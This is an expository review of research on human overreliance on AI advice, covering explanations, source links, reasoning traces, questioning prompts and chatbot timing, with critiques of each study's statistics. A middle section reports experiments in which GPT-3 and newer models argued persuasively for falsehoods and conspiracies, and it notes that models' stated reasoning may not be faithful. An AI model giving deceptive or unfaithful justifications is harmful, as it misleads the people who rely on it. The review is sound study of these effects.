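Language models usually follow an answer with a few sentences that support it. These explanations need not reflect how the model produced the answer, and they can be as fluent for a wrong answer as for a right one. In the main experiment on such explanations, they made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Links to sources helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, although most people never opened them.

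### Does the explanation show how the model got its answer?

Researchers call an explanation faithful if it describes how the model arrived at its answer. The highlighted words in the beer reviews were meant to do this, but a language model that justifies its answer may just be writing a plausible case for it. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* that even developers find it extremely difficult to judge whether such an explanation is faithful.

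Many users assume that a language model's explanation describes how it reached its answer. Kim and colleagues asked 16 people to answer factual and mathematical questions with ChatGPT while thinking aloud. Nine of them thought its responses did this more or less faithfully, especially when it worked step by step or cited sources. One participant who knew a lot about language models disagreed and said ChatGPT was just "trained to provide answers that look like an explanation". Developers often train models on people's preferences between responses, and people tend to prefer longer and more detailed ones. Kim and colleagues think this is probably why models explain themselves by default.

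As Fok and Weld argued, an explanation's faithfulness matters less for a single decision than whether it helps the person verify the answer. Language models also give plausible reasons for wrong answers, which is a more serious problem for overreliance than unfaithfulness.

### Equally convincing reasons for right and wrong answers

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) describes an early experiment in which 80 crowdworkers checked claims with the help of a language model's explanations or a search engine. People relied too much on the language model when its explanation was wrong, and the researchers warned against using such explanations in place of reading the retrieved passages. But the experiment had only 16 people per condition.

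Kim and colleagues followed their think-aloud study with a preregistered online experiment on 308 American adults. Each person answered eight yes-or-no or either-or questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Each question came with a prewritten response from "Theta", a fictional AI. Theta was right on four questions and wrong on four. In each set of four, one response gave only the answer, one added an explanation, one added three links to sources, and one added both. Participants never found out whether an answer was right.

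GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, wrote the explanations. For every question, the researchers asked it why the right answer was correct and, separately, why the wrong answer was correct. They then made only minor edits to the explanations.

| | Answer only | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed when Theta was right | 67% | 78% | 73% | 80% |
| Agreed when Theta was wrong | 78% | 83% | 68% | 77% |
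| Rating of the justification when Theta was right (1–7) | 2.58 | 5.52 | 4.45 | 5.99 |
| Rating of the justification when Theta was wrong (1–7) | 2.81 | 5.51 | 3.90 | 5.44 |

When answers had no sources, participants rated the justification for wrong answers as highly as for right ones. Explanations also made participants more confident and less curious. They wanted to ask a follow-up question after 65% of wrong answers with no explanation or sources, compared with 28% of wrong answers with an explanation.

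The evidence that explanations increased acceptance is stronger for right answers than for wrong ones. Without sources, the rise for right answers was significant (*p* = 0.002), but the main analysis does not test the rise for wrong answers separately. A rough calculation from the percentages suggests that the five-point rise for wrong answers without sources could easily be due to chance, while the nine-point rise with sources probably isn't. The average rise, about seven points, is also unlikely to be due to chance.

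The experiment had no group without an AI, so the high agreement with wrong answers does not measure how much the AI misled people. Many of these mistakes would have happened anyway. The researchers had chosen questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study got right, so the wrong answer was usually the one people already found more plausible. That is why participants who saw only an answer agreed with Theta more often when it was wrong.

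Participants also saw responses with and without an explanation in the same session, which may have made the answers without one look suspicious. In their comments, 28 participants said they went against Theta when it gave no explanation. Part of the difference could therefore come from distrust of unusually short answers rather than from the persuasiveness of explanations.

### Links to sources

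Sources helped more than explanations did. When participants saw no explanation, adding sources made them agree with right answers six percentage points more often and with wrong answers ten percentage points less often. The difference between these two effects was significant (*p* = 0.002), so sources seem to have helped participants tell right answers from wrong ones, not just made them less likely to agree overall.

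However, participants opened a link on only 26% of the questions that had links, and 189 of the 308 never opened any. When Theta was wrong, those who opened a link still got only 37% of the questions right, compared with 24% for those who didn't. People chose whether to click, so the links may not have caused all of this difference. The links were also unusually good. The researchers had found that they were real, relevant and generally accurate, whereas other research has found that AI search tools often cite pages that do not support their statements.

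In the think-aloud study, people checked sources 64% of the time. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, because people in this study used a live ChatGPT and often had to request the sources. Still, the gap is consistent with the earlier suspicion that thinking aloud makes people more careful.

Whether to show an explanation along with the sources depends on how often the AI is right. Participants did best with sources alone on the questions Theta got wrong, and with both on those it got right. If people responded in the same way to an AI of any accuracy, they would be more accurate overall with sources alone when the AI is right less than about 57% of the time, and with both when it is right more often. Most people would rarely use a model less accurate than that, so a developer who cared only about immediate accuracy would show both. Participants also rated responses with both more highly.

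### Explanations that contradict themselves

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, Theta answered that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. In another, Theta answered that skin contains a higher percentage of water than the lungs, then gave 64% for skin and 83% for the lungs.

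Participants agreed with the wrong answer 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% of the time when it did not (*p* = 0.002). Kim and colleagues suggest that software could detect contradictions and highlight them for users. This is promising, but the contradictions occurred on three particular questions and were not randomly assigned, so those wrong answers may have been easier to reject for other reasons.

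The paper's introduction also claims that people overrelied less with a contradictory explanation than with none. The table implies that people agreed with about 73% of wrong answers that had no explanation, compared with 70% of those that had a contradictory one. That difference is too small to support the claim.

The 70% is remarkable because these explanations contained the evidence needed to reject the answer. Checking them took one comparison or, for Brazil, easy arithmetic, which is far less work than most explanations in earlier experiments required. Either people did not read closely or they did not expect the explanation to contradict the answer above it.

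### Deliberately misleading explanations

*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered experiment on what happens when an AI argues for falsehoods. The 1,192 participants each rated 20 statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), then saw an AI's verdict and could revise their rating. About half judged news headlines and the rest trivia. Some saw only a label, "This is TRUE" or "This is FALSE", and others also saw an explanation by GPT-3, an older language model. About half of the verdicts were wrong.

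Because each person saw either labels or explanations throughout, a label without an explanation would not have stood out as it might have in the Theta experiment. The researchers also filtered the explanations for relevance and checked them by hand, so they tested GPT-3 at close to its best.

In the paper's regression, a false label alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72 points. Adding an explanation raised belief in false headlines by a further 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by a further 0.72 points. The label therefore accounted for roughly 70% of the total effect.

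Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations were more persuasive than honest ones, changing people's ratings by 0.40 points more on true headlines and 0.29 points more on false ones. The researchers suggest that deceptive explanations may be more novel or emotional. A simpler possibility is that people's first ratings were mostly on the correct side of the scale, so honest explanations could move them only a little further, while deceptive ones could move them a long way. This comparison was not preregistered, and it does not show that lies are inherently more convincing.

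One of the paper's trivia examples is mislabeled, which casts some doubt on the trivia materials. The paper lists "The black box in a plane is black" as true and treats an explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive, but flight recorders are orange. The mistake does not affect the main results, which concern headlines.

People were less persuaded by logically invalid explanations, in which the verdict would not follow even if every statement were true. To support a headline about the broadcaster Newsmax's plans to expand, for instance, GPT-3 said that Newsmax had backed Donald Trump and hired his former campaign manager. Both could be true of a company with no plans to expand. Invalid deceptive explanations lowered belief in false headlines by 0.35 points compared with valid ones (*p* = 0.02). One sentence in the paper describes this as an increase, but the coefficient is negative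 and the abstract and heading describe a decrease. For true headlines, the estimate was similar (−0.31) but not significant.

The researchers conclude that teaching logic could protect people, but they did not train anyone. A reader who checked only the logic would also miss false premises in a valid argument.

No personal trait clearly protected people from deceptive explanations. High scorers on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers, were not significantly more resistant. People who trusted AI more were more easily misled by labels alone, but adding explanations did not significantly strengthen this link. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a headline's topic were more likely to believe a false headline after a deceptive explanation (*p* = 0.02). Danry and colleagues suggest that overconfidence may be the reason. If people rated their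 knowledge after reading the explanation, the explanation may instead have made them feel better informed.

Newer models can also argue for falsehoods. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a language model that argued for or against it. The models could substantially raise or lower belief, and the truth had no consistent advantage. People rated the model as more informative when it promoted the conspiracy. However, debunking produced more of the large changes in belief, and later corrections could undo the effect of promoting a conspiracy. Because the study tested whole conversations, it shows how persuasive a model can be, not what an explanation adds to an answer.

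### Showing people the reasoning steps

Many recent models write out a long series of reasoning steps before they answer, which improves their performance. Several studies have found that models' answers do not always depend on these steps, even though the steps look like a record of how the model reached its answer. Studies have also found that either the steps or the answer can be wrong while the other is right.

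Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested whether seeing a model's reasoning steps helps people judge its answer. They recruited 125 people who had finished high school and showed each eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation, but few could be expected to solve the problems. DeepSeek R1, which shows its full reasoning, had answered half of each person's problems correctly. Participants judged whether each answer was right and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment.

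There were five groups of 25. One saw only the answers, and another also saw the full reasoning steps. A third saw a summary of the steps, which is closer to what OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show their users. The other two saw explanations that a different model had written afterwards. One of these groups saw arguments for the answer, and the other saw arguments on both sides.

| | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Found the explanation helpful |
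|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60% | 54% | – |
| Full reasoning steps | 75% | 54% | 57% |
| Summary of the steps | 66% | 51% | 64% |
| Argument for the answer | 74% | 58% | 83% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 72% |

In Palod and colleagues' study, people who saw the full reasoning steps accepted many more right answers and no more wrong ones. Their judgments were correct 60.4% of the time, the same as for people who saw arguments on both sides. The share of accepted answers that were wrong, which the researchers call false trust, was highest when people saw no explanation. These figures do not support the researchers' conclusions that reasoning steps make people accept more answers "regardless of their correctness" and that only arguments on both sides help people tell right from wrong.

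The results are also too weak to show that reasoning steps help. Each figure for wrong answers rests on about 100 judgments by 25 people, so differences of seven or eight points could easily be due to chance, and the paper's main text reports no significance tests. At most, the results suggest that none of these explanations helped very much, since even the best groups did only about ten points better than random guessing.

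Participants accepted wrong answers least often when they saw arguments on both sides, and this format may deserve a larger test. In the LSAT experiment by Bansal and colleagues, however, arguments for two answers were no better than an argument for one.

The helpfulness ratings show how poorly people judge faithfulness. Participants were asked whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They gave the highest ratings to the one-sided arguments, although a different model had written these after the answer existed. The reasoning steps got the lowest ratings, even though they were the only text the answering model had produced while reaching its answer.

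When people found the reasoning steps helpful, they were worse at judging the answers. They accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly. When they found the steps unhelpful, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly. Most of the answers in that second group were wrong, so confusing steps may be a sign that an answer is wrong. If so, a tidy summary could remove a clue that readers were able to use.

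*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) planted errors in a model's reasoning steps. People's trust depended mainly on whether they agreed with the model's answer, even when the reasoning was flawed. People who agreed more with the model and trusted it more also noticed fewer errors. This is only a correlation, and noticing an error could itself lower agreement and trust.

### How readily people accept a chatbot's answer

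The paper on "cognitive surrender" that Dolan described, *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026), is about whether people accept a language model's answers. Shaw and Nave use the term for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. In their three preregistered experiments, with a total of 1,372 people, every AI answer came with a short rationale. They never removed the rationale or compared it with anything else, so the experiments cannot show what explanations add.

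Participants solved seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but most people first think it costs ten. Participants could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o, which had hidden instructions to give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one.

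In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and found out immediately whether they were right. The table shows the share of correct answers in the first and third experiments.

| | No AI | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third experiment, no payment or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
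| Third experiment, payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

The accuracy figures for people with an AI include puzzles on which they never consulted it, nearly half of the puzzles in the first experiment. When they consulted it, they followed right answers 93% of the time and wrong ones 80% of the time. The figures imply that people who did not consult the AI solved at least 44% of the puzzles on which it would have been wrong. That is about the same as people with no AI, so the fall in accuracy came from those who consulted it.

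The 80% probably overstates how much people surrendered. The AI's wrong answer was always the one that first comes to mind, and people with no AI got more than half of the puzzles wrong. Someone who had already settled on ten cents and asked the chatbot to check would have had their mistake confirmed, which is different from handing over the thinking. That is still harmful, and access to the AI made people more confident (77% on average, compared with 65% without it). Shaw himself told Dolan that the puzzles do not fully show how people use AI in everyday life.

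With payment and feedback, people who consulted the AI rejected its wrong answers 42% of the time, up from 20%. They also followed slightly more of its right answers, so they became more discerning about the advice they asked for. But much of the improvement in accuracy seems to come from people getting better at the puzzles in general. Their accuracy rose by 22 points without the AI and by 15 points when the AI was wrong. Accuracy was therefore 12 points lower with a wrong AI than with no AI in the ordinary condition, and 19 points lower with payment and feedback. The increase from 12 to 19 points could be chance, because each person solved only one puzzle without the AI.

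The researchers tested payment and feedback only together, so the results don't show which mattered more. The bonus in the maze experiments reduced overreliance without any feedback, so payment may well have contributed here. Feedback could have helped by showing people that the AI was often wrong and that the obvious answer was wrong too.

Unlike in the study of headlines, some traits seemed to protect people in these experiments. In the first, people with higher scores on a short intelligence test followed fewer wrong answers, and people who trusted AI more followed more of them. People with high Need for Cognition scores were more accurate when the AI was wrong, but once they had consulted it, they were not significantly less likely to follow it. Part of their advantage may have come from consulting it less often. In the second experiment, which gave some participants only 30 seconds per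 puzzle, trust in AI again predicted how often people followed its answers, but intelligence and Need for Cognition did not.

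## Prompts for critical thought added to language-model assistants

In most of the experiments so far, people chose between a few answers. People now also use language models to write reports, essays and summaries, where there may be no single right answer. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) points out that most measures against overreliance target decisions, and that researchers have paid less attention to writing, where people want to work without interruption. In the main experiment on forcing people to think about AI-written drafts, people who answered questions about the AI's assumptions missed fewer of its mistakes than people who answered what-if questions, but neither group did significantly better than people who got no questions.

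### Why plans are hard to check

Before an assistant starts a long piece of work, it often shows the user a plan of the steps it will take. In principle, the user can then correct a misunderstanding before it affects the whole document. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) argue that people may accept a plausible plan as uncritically as any other AI output.

Checking a plan is harder than checking a single answer. A person has to decide whether each step is sound, whether the steps suit the task and whether anything is missing. A missing step is hard to notice because it isn't on the screen. A plan also depends on unstated assumptions, such as who will read the document or which sources are reliable. If the draft follows a faulty plan, comparing the two won't reveal the plan's faults, and the person has to go back to the source material.

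Ghosh and colleagues recruited 214 people in Britain and the United States through Prolific, an online recruitment service, and gave them five writing tasks. After a short warm-up, participants worked on an analysis of product reviews, a persuasive essay, a set of council minutes that needed reorganising and a summary of a news article. For each of these tasks, they all reviewed the same plan and draft, which GPT-4o had produced beforehand, and did no writing themselves. Three of the plans contained a planted mistake: a wrong step in the review analysis, a missing step for the minutes and irrelevant steps for the news summary. The drafts carried over these mistakes.

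Participants rated how ready the plan and draft were for use, completed the step assigned to their group, and rated them again. They then wrote feedback for the AI, with the chance of a bonus for high-quality comments. There were four groups:

- The assumptions group (45 people) picked at least one step of the plan and said what the AI had assumed in choosing it. They could select an assumption from a list or write their own.
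- The what-if group (50 people) picked the step they thought most critical and considered what would happen if it changed or failed.
- The combined group (59 people) answered the assumptions questions and then the what-if questions.
- The control group (60 people) just clicked a button marked "Proceed".

To measure overreliance, the researchers read the feedback on the three faulty plans and counted how often people accepted the output without identifying the mistake. This test is more demanding than rejecting a wrong answer, because people had to find and describe the problem. It could also misclassify someone as overreliant who noticed the mistake but did not write it down.

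### One kind of question did better than another

Overreliance was lowest in the assumptions group and highest in the what-if group, a significant difference (*p* = 0.008 after correction for multiple comparisons). The reported effect size implies a gap of roughly 15 to 19 percentage points, or about half a mistake per person out of a possible three. No other pair of groups differed significantly. The experiment therefore shows that assumptions questions worked better than what-if questions, but it doesn't show that either worked better than a "Proceed" button. The abstract's claim that assumptions questions "most effectively reduced overreliance" goes further than these results.

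Even the significant result is less secure than it looks from its *p*-value, because the test treats 285 judgments from 95 people as independent. One of the comparisons from the 2020 food experiment has the same problem.

The two kinds of question differed in the information they gave as well as the thinking they called for. GPT-4o wrote the assumptions questions separately for each step of each plan and listed specific assumptions to choose from, while the what-if questions followed a fixed template. A list of assumptions behind a faulty step may have hinted at what was wrong with it. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that it is better to have people analyse the AI's argument than test hypotheses about it, but the extra information could also explain the result.

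In an appendix analysis that adjusts for the task and participants' traits, accuracy across all five tasks was 33% for the assumptions group, 42% for the combined group, 52% for the control group and 58% for the what-if group. This reverses the order in the main results, yet the paper describes the two sets of results as consistent.

The most likely explanation is that the researchers coded the outcome backwards, so that the model predicted mistakes instead of correct judgments. In the same analysis, people appear to do better on the faulty plans than on the sound ones, which also contradicts the main results, and open-minded thinkers appear to do worse. Reversing the coding would remove both oddities. The assumptions group would then have been right 67% of the time and the control group 48%, which would be the paper's best evidence that the questions helped. But the appendix gives *p*-values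 of both 0.002 and 0.33 for this comparison, and a correction for multiple comparisons can't explain so large a gap, so the analysis as it stands can't show whether the questions helped.

Other forcing designs have failed more clearly. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports an experiment in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced, particularly among people with low Need for Cognition scores.

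### Trust, effort and helpfulness

Ghosh and colleagues treated changes in the readiness ratings as a sign that people had reconsidered their trust in the AI's work. The assumptions group changed its ratings significantly more often than the control group or the what-if group (*p* = 0.03 for each comparison), but these differences were no longer significant once the researchers accounted for repeated answers from the same person and for individual traits. Changes in either direction counted, so someone who became more satisfied with a faulty plan would have been counted as having reconsidered. The researchers warn that revising a judgment doesn't necessarily improve it.

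Ratings of overall mental load, which covered effort, time pressure and frustration among other things, did not differ significantly between the four groups (*p* = 0.39), so the questions did not noticeably add to people's workload. People found the assumptions questions alone less mentally demanding than the combined questions (*p* = 0.01), but not significantly less demanding than the what-if questions. The paper does not compare how long each group took, so it is unclear how much time the questions add. That gap is important because the feature is meant for everyday office work, where someone might review several plans a day.

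People found the combined questions more helpful than the questions that worked best. The combined questions were rated significantly higher than the assumptions questions (*p* = 0.0001) and the what-if questions (*p* = 0.01), but they did not significantly reduce overreliance compared with any other condition. Perhaps people assume that more questions mean a more thorough check. According to the abstract, people also considered what-if questions more helpful than assumptions questions, but that difference was not significant.

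In separate interviews, 12 people tried the assumptions questions, the what-if questions and the "Proceed" button while thinking aloud. Six preferred the assumptions questions overall, four preferred the what-if questions, and one preferred the button because it let them concentrate. If anything, the group leaned the opposite way from the abstract. Seven thought the assumptions questions best supported critical thinking, and five thought the what-if questions did.

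The interviews also suggest how the questions might help. Five of the 12 had started with the draft and concentrated on its text, and three had consulted the plan only when needed. The questions prompted people to look at steps they had skipped and often to return to the source material. One participant had skimmed the draft of the review analysis and did not know where to start checking it. When asked about assumptions, they went back to one step and realised that the AI seemed to rely on information that was not in the source. Others found the what-if questions tiring, and one said they "interrupted my thought process".

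Participants repeated the same two tasks with each version, which weakens these comparisons. By the third round they knew the material well, and a question could seem redundant simply because they had already found the mistake. Ghosh and colleagues varied the order of the versions to balance this out, but with 12 people that could only partly correct for it.

### Turning an explanation into a question

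An earlier study, *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2023), had a clearer result. In it, 204 people judged whether statements on divisive subjects were logically valid. Some got no help, some got an AI's verdict with an explanation, and others got the relevant information from the AI as a question. For example, instead of saying that a conclusion does not follow from the reason given, such a system might ask whether it does. People who got questions were significantly better at recognising flawed statements than people who got explanations or no help.

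This measures how well people actually reasoned rather than how well they thought they had. The result is surprising because the AI was always right, so people who got ordinary explanations could have been right every time by accepting its verdicts. Evidently, having to find the answer themselves helped people more than being told it.

However, an experiment with an AI that is never wrong cannot test what happens when the AI's questions are misguided. A question based on a faulty analysis could lead people to see a flaw that isn't there, much as explanations without recommendations misled people in the exercise experiments. The main finding also concerns flawed statements, and people would reject those more often even if the questions only made them suspicious.

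The idea has since spread faster than the evidence for it. Microsoft's design guidance page *AI-framed questioning* gives it as an example of how to encourage appropriate reliance, but warns that measures against overreliance can backfire and that developers should test them with their own users. *Questions* (2025) proposes but does not test a taxonomy of questions, inspired by Socratic dialogue, for a "reflection machine" that would question decision-makers instead of giving them recommendations. The assumptions and what-if questions that Ghosh and colleagues tested are similar, and their weaker results suggest that a question's wording and content matter a great deal. All of these differ from the clarifying questions that a chatbot asks before it answers, which are meant to find out what the user wants (*Is That Clear?*, 2026).

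### Working alone before using a chatbot

It is easy to have people answer first when the answer is a single choice. For longer work, the nearest equivalent is to make them start without the assistant. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, tested this with 393 Americans who played members of a city council. A company that had contaminated the town's water was offering a settlement, and participants wrote an essay explaining whether to accept it. They worked from seven documents, including a leaked company estimate, a campaign pamphlet and an irrelevant interview with the company's founder.

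Participants had either 10 or 30 minutes. Some could use a chatbot based on GPT-4o throughout, some only in the first third, some only in the last third and some not at all. Essays earned a point for each valid argument, each reference to a document and each comment on a source's trustworthiness, and lost points for invented material, repetition and writing errors. A language model graded the essays, and one of the researchers checked 100 participants' essays by hand and mostly agreed with its grades. The one-sidedness score was the difference between the number of arguments for and against the settlement. After writing, participants summarised as many of the documents as they could remember.

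| | Chatbot in first third | Chatbot throughout | Chatbot in last third | No chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay score, 10 minutes | 3.80 | 3.49 | 1.86 | 2.75 |
| Essay score, 30 minutes | 4.51 | 4.71 | 5.77 | 5.76 |
| One-sidedness, 30 minutes | 3.79 | 3.34 | 3.42 | 4.41 |
| Documents recalled (out of 7), 30 minutes | 2.23 | 2.03 | 2.56 | 2.99 |

When people had 10 minutes to write an essay, those who had to start alone and got the chatbot at the end wrote significantly worse essays than those who had it from the start. Many of those who got it late said they didn't have enough time left to use it properly. This is the clearest evidence that delaying access can make people's work worse, because everyone had the same deadline. In the alien task, people under time pressure also got less done when they had to answer first.

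With 30 minutes, the order reversed, but the evidence is weaker. According to the abstract, having the chatbot from the start "impaired" performance when there was enough time, but no two groups' essay scores differed significantly at 30 minutes. The effect of the chatbot's timing did depend significantly on how long people had (*p* < 0.001), though much of that could come from the large differences at 10 minutes. People who got the chatbot late scored no higher than people who never had it, so at best, late access did not lower essay scores.

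Among people given 30 minutes, those who got the chatbot at the end wrote significantly less one-sided essays than those with no chatbot, and made about as many arguments. Eight of them had argued only against the settlement until the chatbot became available, then added an average of about two arguments in favour that also appeared in its responses. They may have reconsidered the question or copied points from a list of pros and cons, and the essay score cannot distinguish between the two.

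Having the chatbot throughout also seems to have made people remember less. Among people given 30 minutes, those who had it throughout recalled about one document fewer than those who never had it (*p* < 0.05). People who lost the chatbot after the first third then had 20 minutes without it, but made hardly any more arguments of their own than people with a 10-minute limit. Those who started alone made about two more. Zhi and colleagues suggest that early answers from the chatbot narrowed people's thinking.

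The researchers also cite earlier studies that favour introducing a language model after people have started a task on their own. Kumar and colleagues found that a model's explanations of mathematics problems helped students most on a later test when the students had tried the problems first. Qin and colleagues found that people doing creative writing came up with ideas that were less original when they used a model throughout than when they got it halfway through.

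### Self-reported critical thinking

Zhi and colleagues also asked participants to rate their own critical thinking. The ratings differed only slightly between groups, and the differences depended on how much time participants had, not on when they could use the chatbot. Someone relying on these ratings alone would have missed the differences in essay scores and recall.

Ghosh and colleagues also asked participants how much the process had prompted critical thinking. The control group gave the lowest ratings, but the four groups did not differ significantly (*p* = 0.61). This may be weaker evidence against self-reports than it seems, because the control group's overreliance did not differ significantly from the other groups' either.

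Participants also described how the process had affected their thinking, and the researchers sorted these descriptions by type of reasoning. The what-if questions were supposed to encourage people to test hypotheses, but people who answered them most often described analysing arguments, while people who answered assumptions questions most often described testing hypotheses. The difference was not significant, but it adds to the doubt about whether the type of thinking explains why the assumptions questions worked better.

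Much of the research on AI and critical thinking relies on surveys. Zhi and colleagues describe one by Lee and colleagues, in which office workers who were more confident in generative AI reported less critical thinking. They also describe one by Gerlich, in which frequent users of AI tools reported weaker critical thinking abilities. Both findings are plausible, but people often judge their own reasoning badly. Even if the reports are accurate, people who think less critically may be more inclined to use and trust AI.

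## How the choice of measure changes which design wins

Overall accuracy and people's ratings of their own thinking can both hide differences between designs. In the 2021 meal experiment, people were about equally accurate with standard and forcing designs when the AI was right 75% of the time. With a much better or worse AI, one of the designs would probably have led to higher accuracy than the other.

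### The AI accuracy at which the designs tie

Buçinca and colleagues reported that people found the right ingredient to remove 56% of the time with standard designs and 57% with forcing designs. When the AI was wrong, which was on a quarter of the questions, the figures were 8% and 27%. The accuracy identity then gives people's accuracy when the AI was right:

standard designs: (0.56 − 0.25 × 0.08) ÷ 0.75 = 0.72

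forcing designs: (0.57 − 0.25 × 0.27) ÷ 0.75 = 0.67

For an AI with accuracy *p*, the designs tie when forcing's 5-point loss after right advice balances its 19-point gain after wrong advice:

*p* × 0.05 = (1 − *p*) × 0.19

*p* = 0.19 ÷ (0.05 + 0.19) ≈ 0.79

If people behaved the same way with any AI, they would be more accurate with forcing designs when the AI is right less than 79% of the time, and with standard designs when it is right more often.

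| AI accuracy | Correct, standard | Correct, forcing | Wrong advice followed per 1,000 questions, standard | Wrong advice followed per 1,000 questions, forcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 46% | 51% | 256 | 192 |
| 75% | 56% | 57% | 160 | 120 |
| 90% | 66% | 63% | 64 | 48 |
| 95% | 69% | 65% | 32 | 24 |

Overreliance is 64% with standard designs and 48% with forcing designs in every row, because it is the share of wrong recommendations that people follow and doesn't depend on how many there are. If the AI's accuracy rose from 75% to 95%, overall accuracy would become higher with standard designs, but overreliance would still be 16 points lower with forcing designs.

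This calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad. Following wrong advice might be much worse than missing right advice, for example if it means giving a patient a harmful drug instead of delaying a useful one. If mistakes after wrong advice cost five times as much, the designs tie when

*p* × 0.05 = 5 × (1 − *p*) × 0.19

*p* = 0.95 ÷ (0.05 + 0.95) = 0.95

Forcing would then be better for any AI that is right less than 95% of the time. Overreliance fell by only 16 points, so some of the 19-point gain came from people making fewer other mistakes. If the heavier penalty applies only when people followed the wrong advice, the designs tie when the AI is right about 94% of the time.

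These figures are very uncertain. The published averages are rounded to the nearest percentage point, and rounding alone could put the first tie between about 75% and 84%. Sampling error matters more, because the overall average for each kind of design has a standard error of about two points, and the difference between them has a standard error of nearly three. Changing the difference by one standard error in either direction puts the tie at roughly 69% or 94%. A slightly larger change in favour of forcing would make forcing more accurate with any AI.

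The AI accuracy at which the designs tie also depends on what counts as a correct decision. If people must also choose the right replacement ingredient, the same calculation gives a tie at about 56%, so standard designs would lead to more accurate decisions with almost any AI accurate enough to be worth using.

People might also behave differently with a better or worse AI. *Beyond Recommender* (2024) compared an AI that recommended answers with two that did not recommend them directly, an "Analyzer" and a "Devil's Advocate". The Devil's Advocate reduced overreliance and increased underreliance whether the AI performed well or badly, and the recommending AI did the opposite. The Analyzer reduced both overreliance and underreliance, but only when the AI performed badly. A calculation that assumes fixed behaviour would not account for such a change.

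### An example for comparing definitions

Researchers also disagree about how to define appropriate reliance. In an invented example, a person judges whether each of 100 dishes is high in fat, first alone and then with an AI's advice. The person and the AI agree on 60 dishes, where both are right about 50 and wrong about 10. They disagree on the other 40.

| | Disagreements | AI right | Person right |
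|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar dishes | 30 | 24 | 6 |
| Familiar dishes | 10 | 2 | 8 |

In total, the AI is right about 76 dishes and the person about 64. The person never changes an answer that the AI agrees with. When they disagree, what happens depends on the design:

- With design X, the person follows the AI on 25 of the unfamiliar dishes and all ten familiar ones.
- With design Y, the person follows the AI on 15 of the unfamiliar dishes and none of the familiar ones.

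Suppose that, for unfamiliar dishes, the AI is right 80% of the time whether or not the person follows it. The person then gets 73 answers right with either design.

### Judging the outcome or the strategy

Fok and Weld call the usual definition of appropriate reliance outcome-graded, because it depends on whether the advice turned out to be right. In the example, overreliance is 96% with design X and 54% with design Y, while underreliance is 5% with X and 18% with Y. The overreliance figures include the ten dishes that the person and the AI both misjudged, even though the advice didn't change the person's answers on those dishes.

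Researchers sometimes combine overreliance and underreliance into one score for appropriate reliance. This score can rise just because people accept more advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, explanations raised it by 2.1 percentage points in one version of the interface and 3.8 in another, but people got no better at overriding wrong advice.

Fok and Weld have two main objections to grading by outcome. First, nobody can know whether relying on advice was appropriate until the result is in. By this standard, a patient who consults the best doctor in the world and has bad luck relied on the doctor inappropriately. Second, two identical cases can get opposite grades. If an AI gives the same advice about two indistinguishable loan applicants, and one repays while the other defaults, following the advice was appropriate for one and inappropriate for the other.

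They prefer strategy-graded reliance, which counts reliance as appropriate when a person follows an AI that is more likely than they are to be right, and uses their own judgment otherwise. Someone who is right 60% of the time and unsure of an answer should accept the advice of an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. Accepting it is still sensible even if the advice turns out to be the AI's one mistake in 100,000.

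The difficulty is deciding what information the person should have used. If they know only the overall records, 76% for the AI and 64% for themselves, they should follow the AI whenever they disagree. By this standard, design X looks much better than design Y, because the person chooses sensibly on 35 of the 40 disagreements with X and on 15 with Y. If they also know that the AI is poor at familiar dishes, they should follow it on the 30 unfamiliar dishes and reject it on the ten familiar ones. The designs are then equal, with 25 sensible choices each.

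Fok and Weld describe several kinds of information a person could use to decide when to rely on an AI. For example, an experienced photographer overrides a camera's automatic exposure in snow because it is known to be unreliable there. Someone who knows that an AI rarely raises false alarms might accept its positive results and check only the negative ones. A person who judges only by overall accuracy cannot do better than the more accurate of the person and the AI, so complementary performance, in which the two together outperform either alone, requires information about the individual case.

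Even perfect reliance does not guarantee good decisions. Fok and Weld imagine two people, Avery and Blake, who sort images into 1,000 categories with an AI that is right only 10% of the time. Its explanations let them recognise every correct answer, and they sort the other images themselves. With the AI, Avery's accuracy rises from 80% to 82% and Blake's from 50% to 55%, yet both have near-perfect outcome-graded reliance. Fok and Weld therefore recommend evaluating designs mainly by overall performance.

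### Separating cases where the advice could matter

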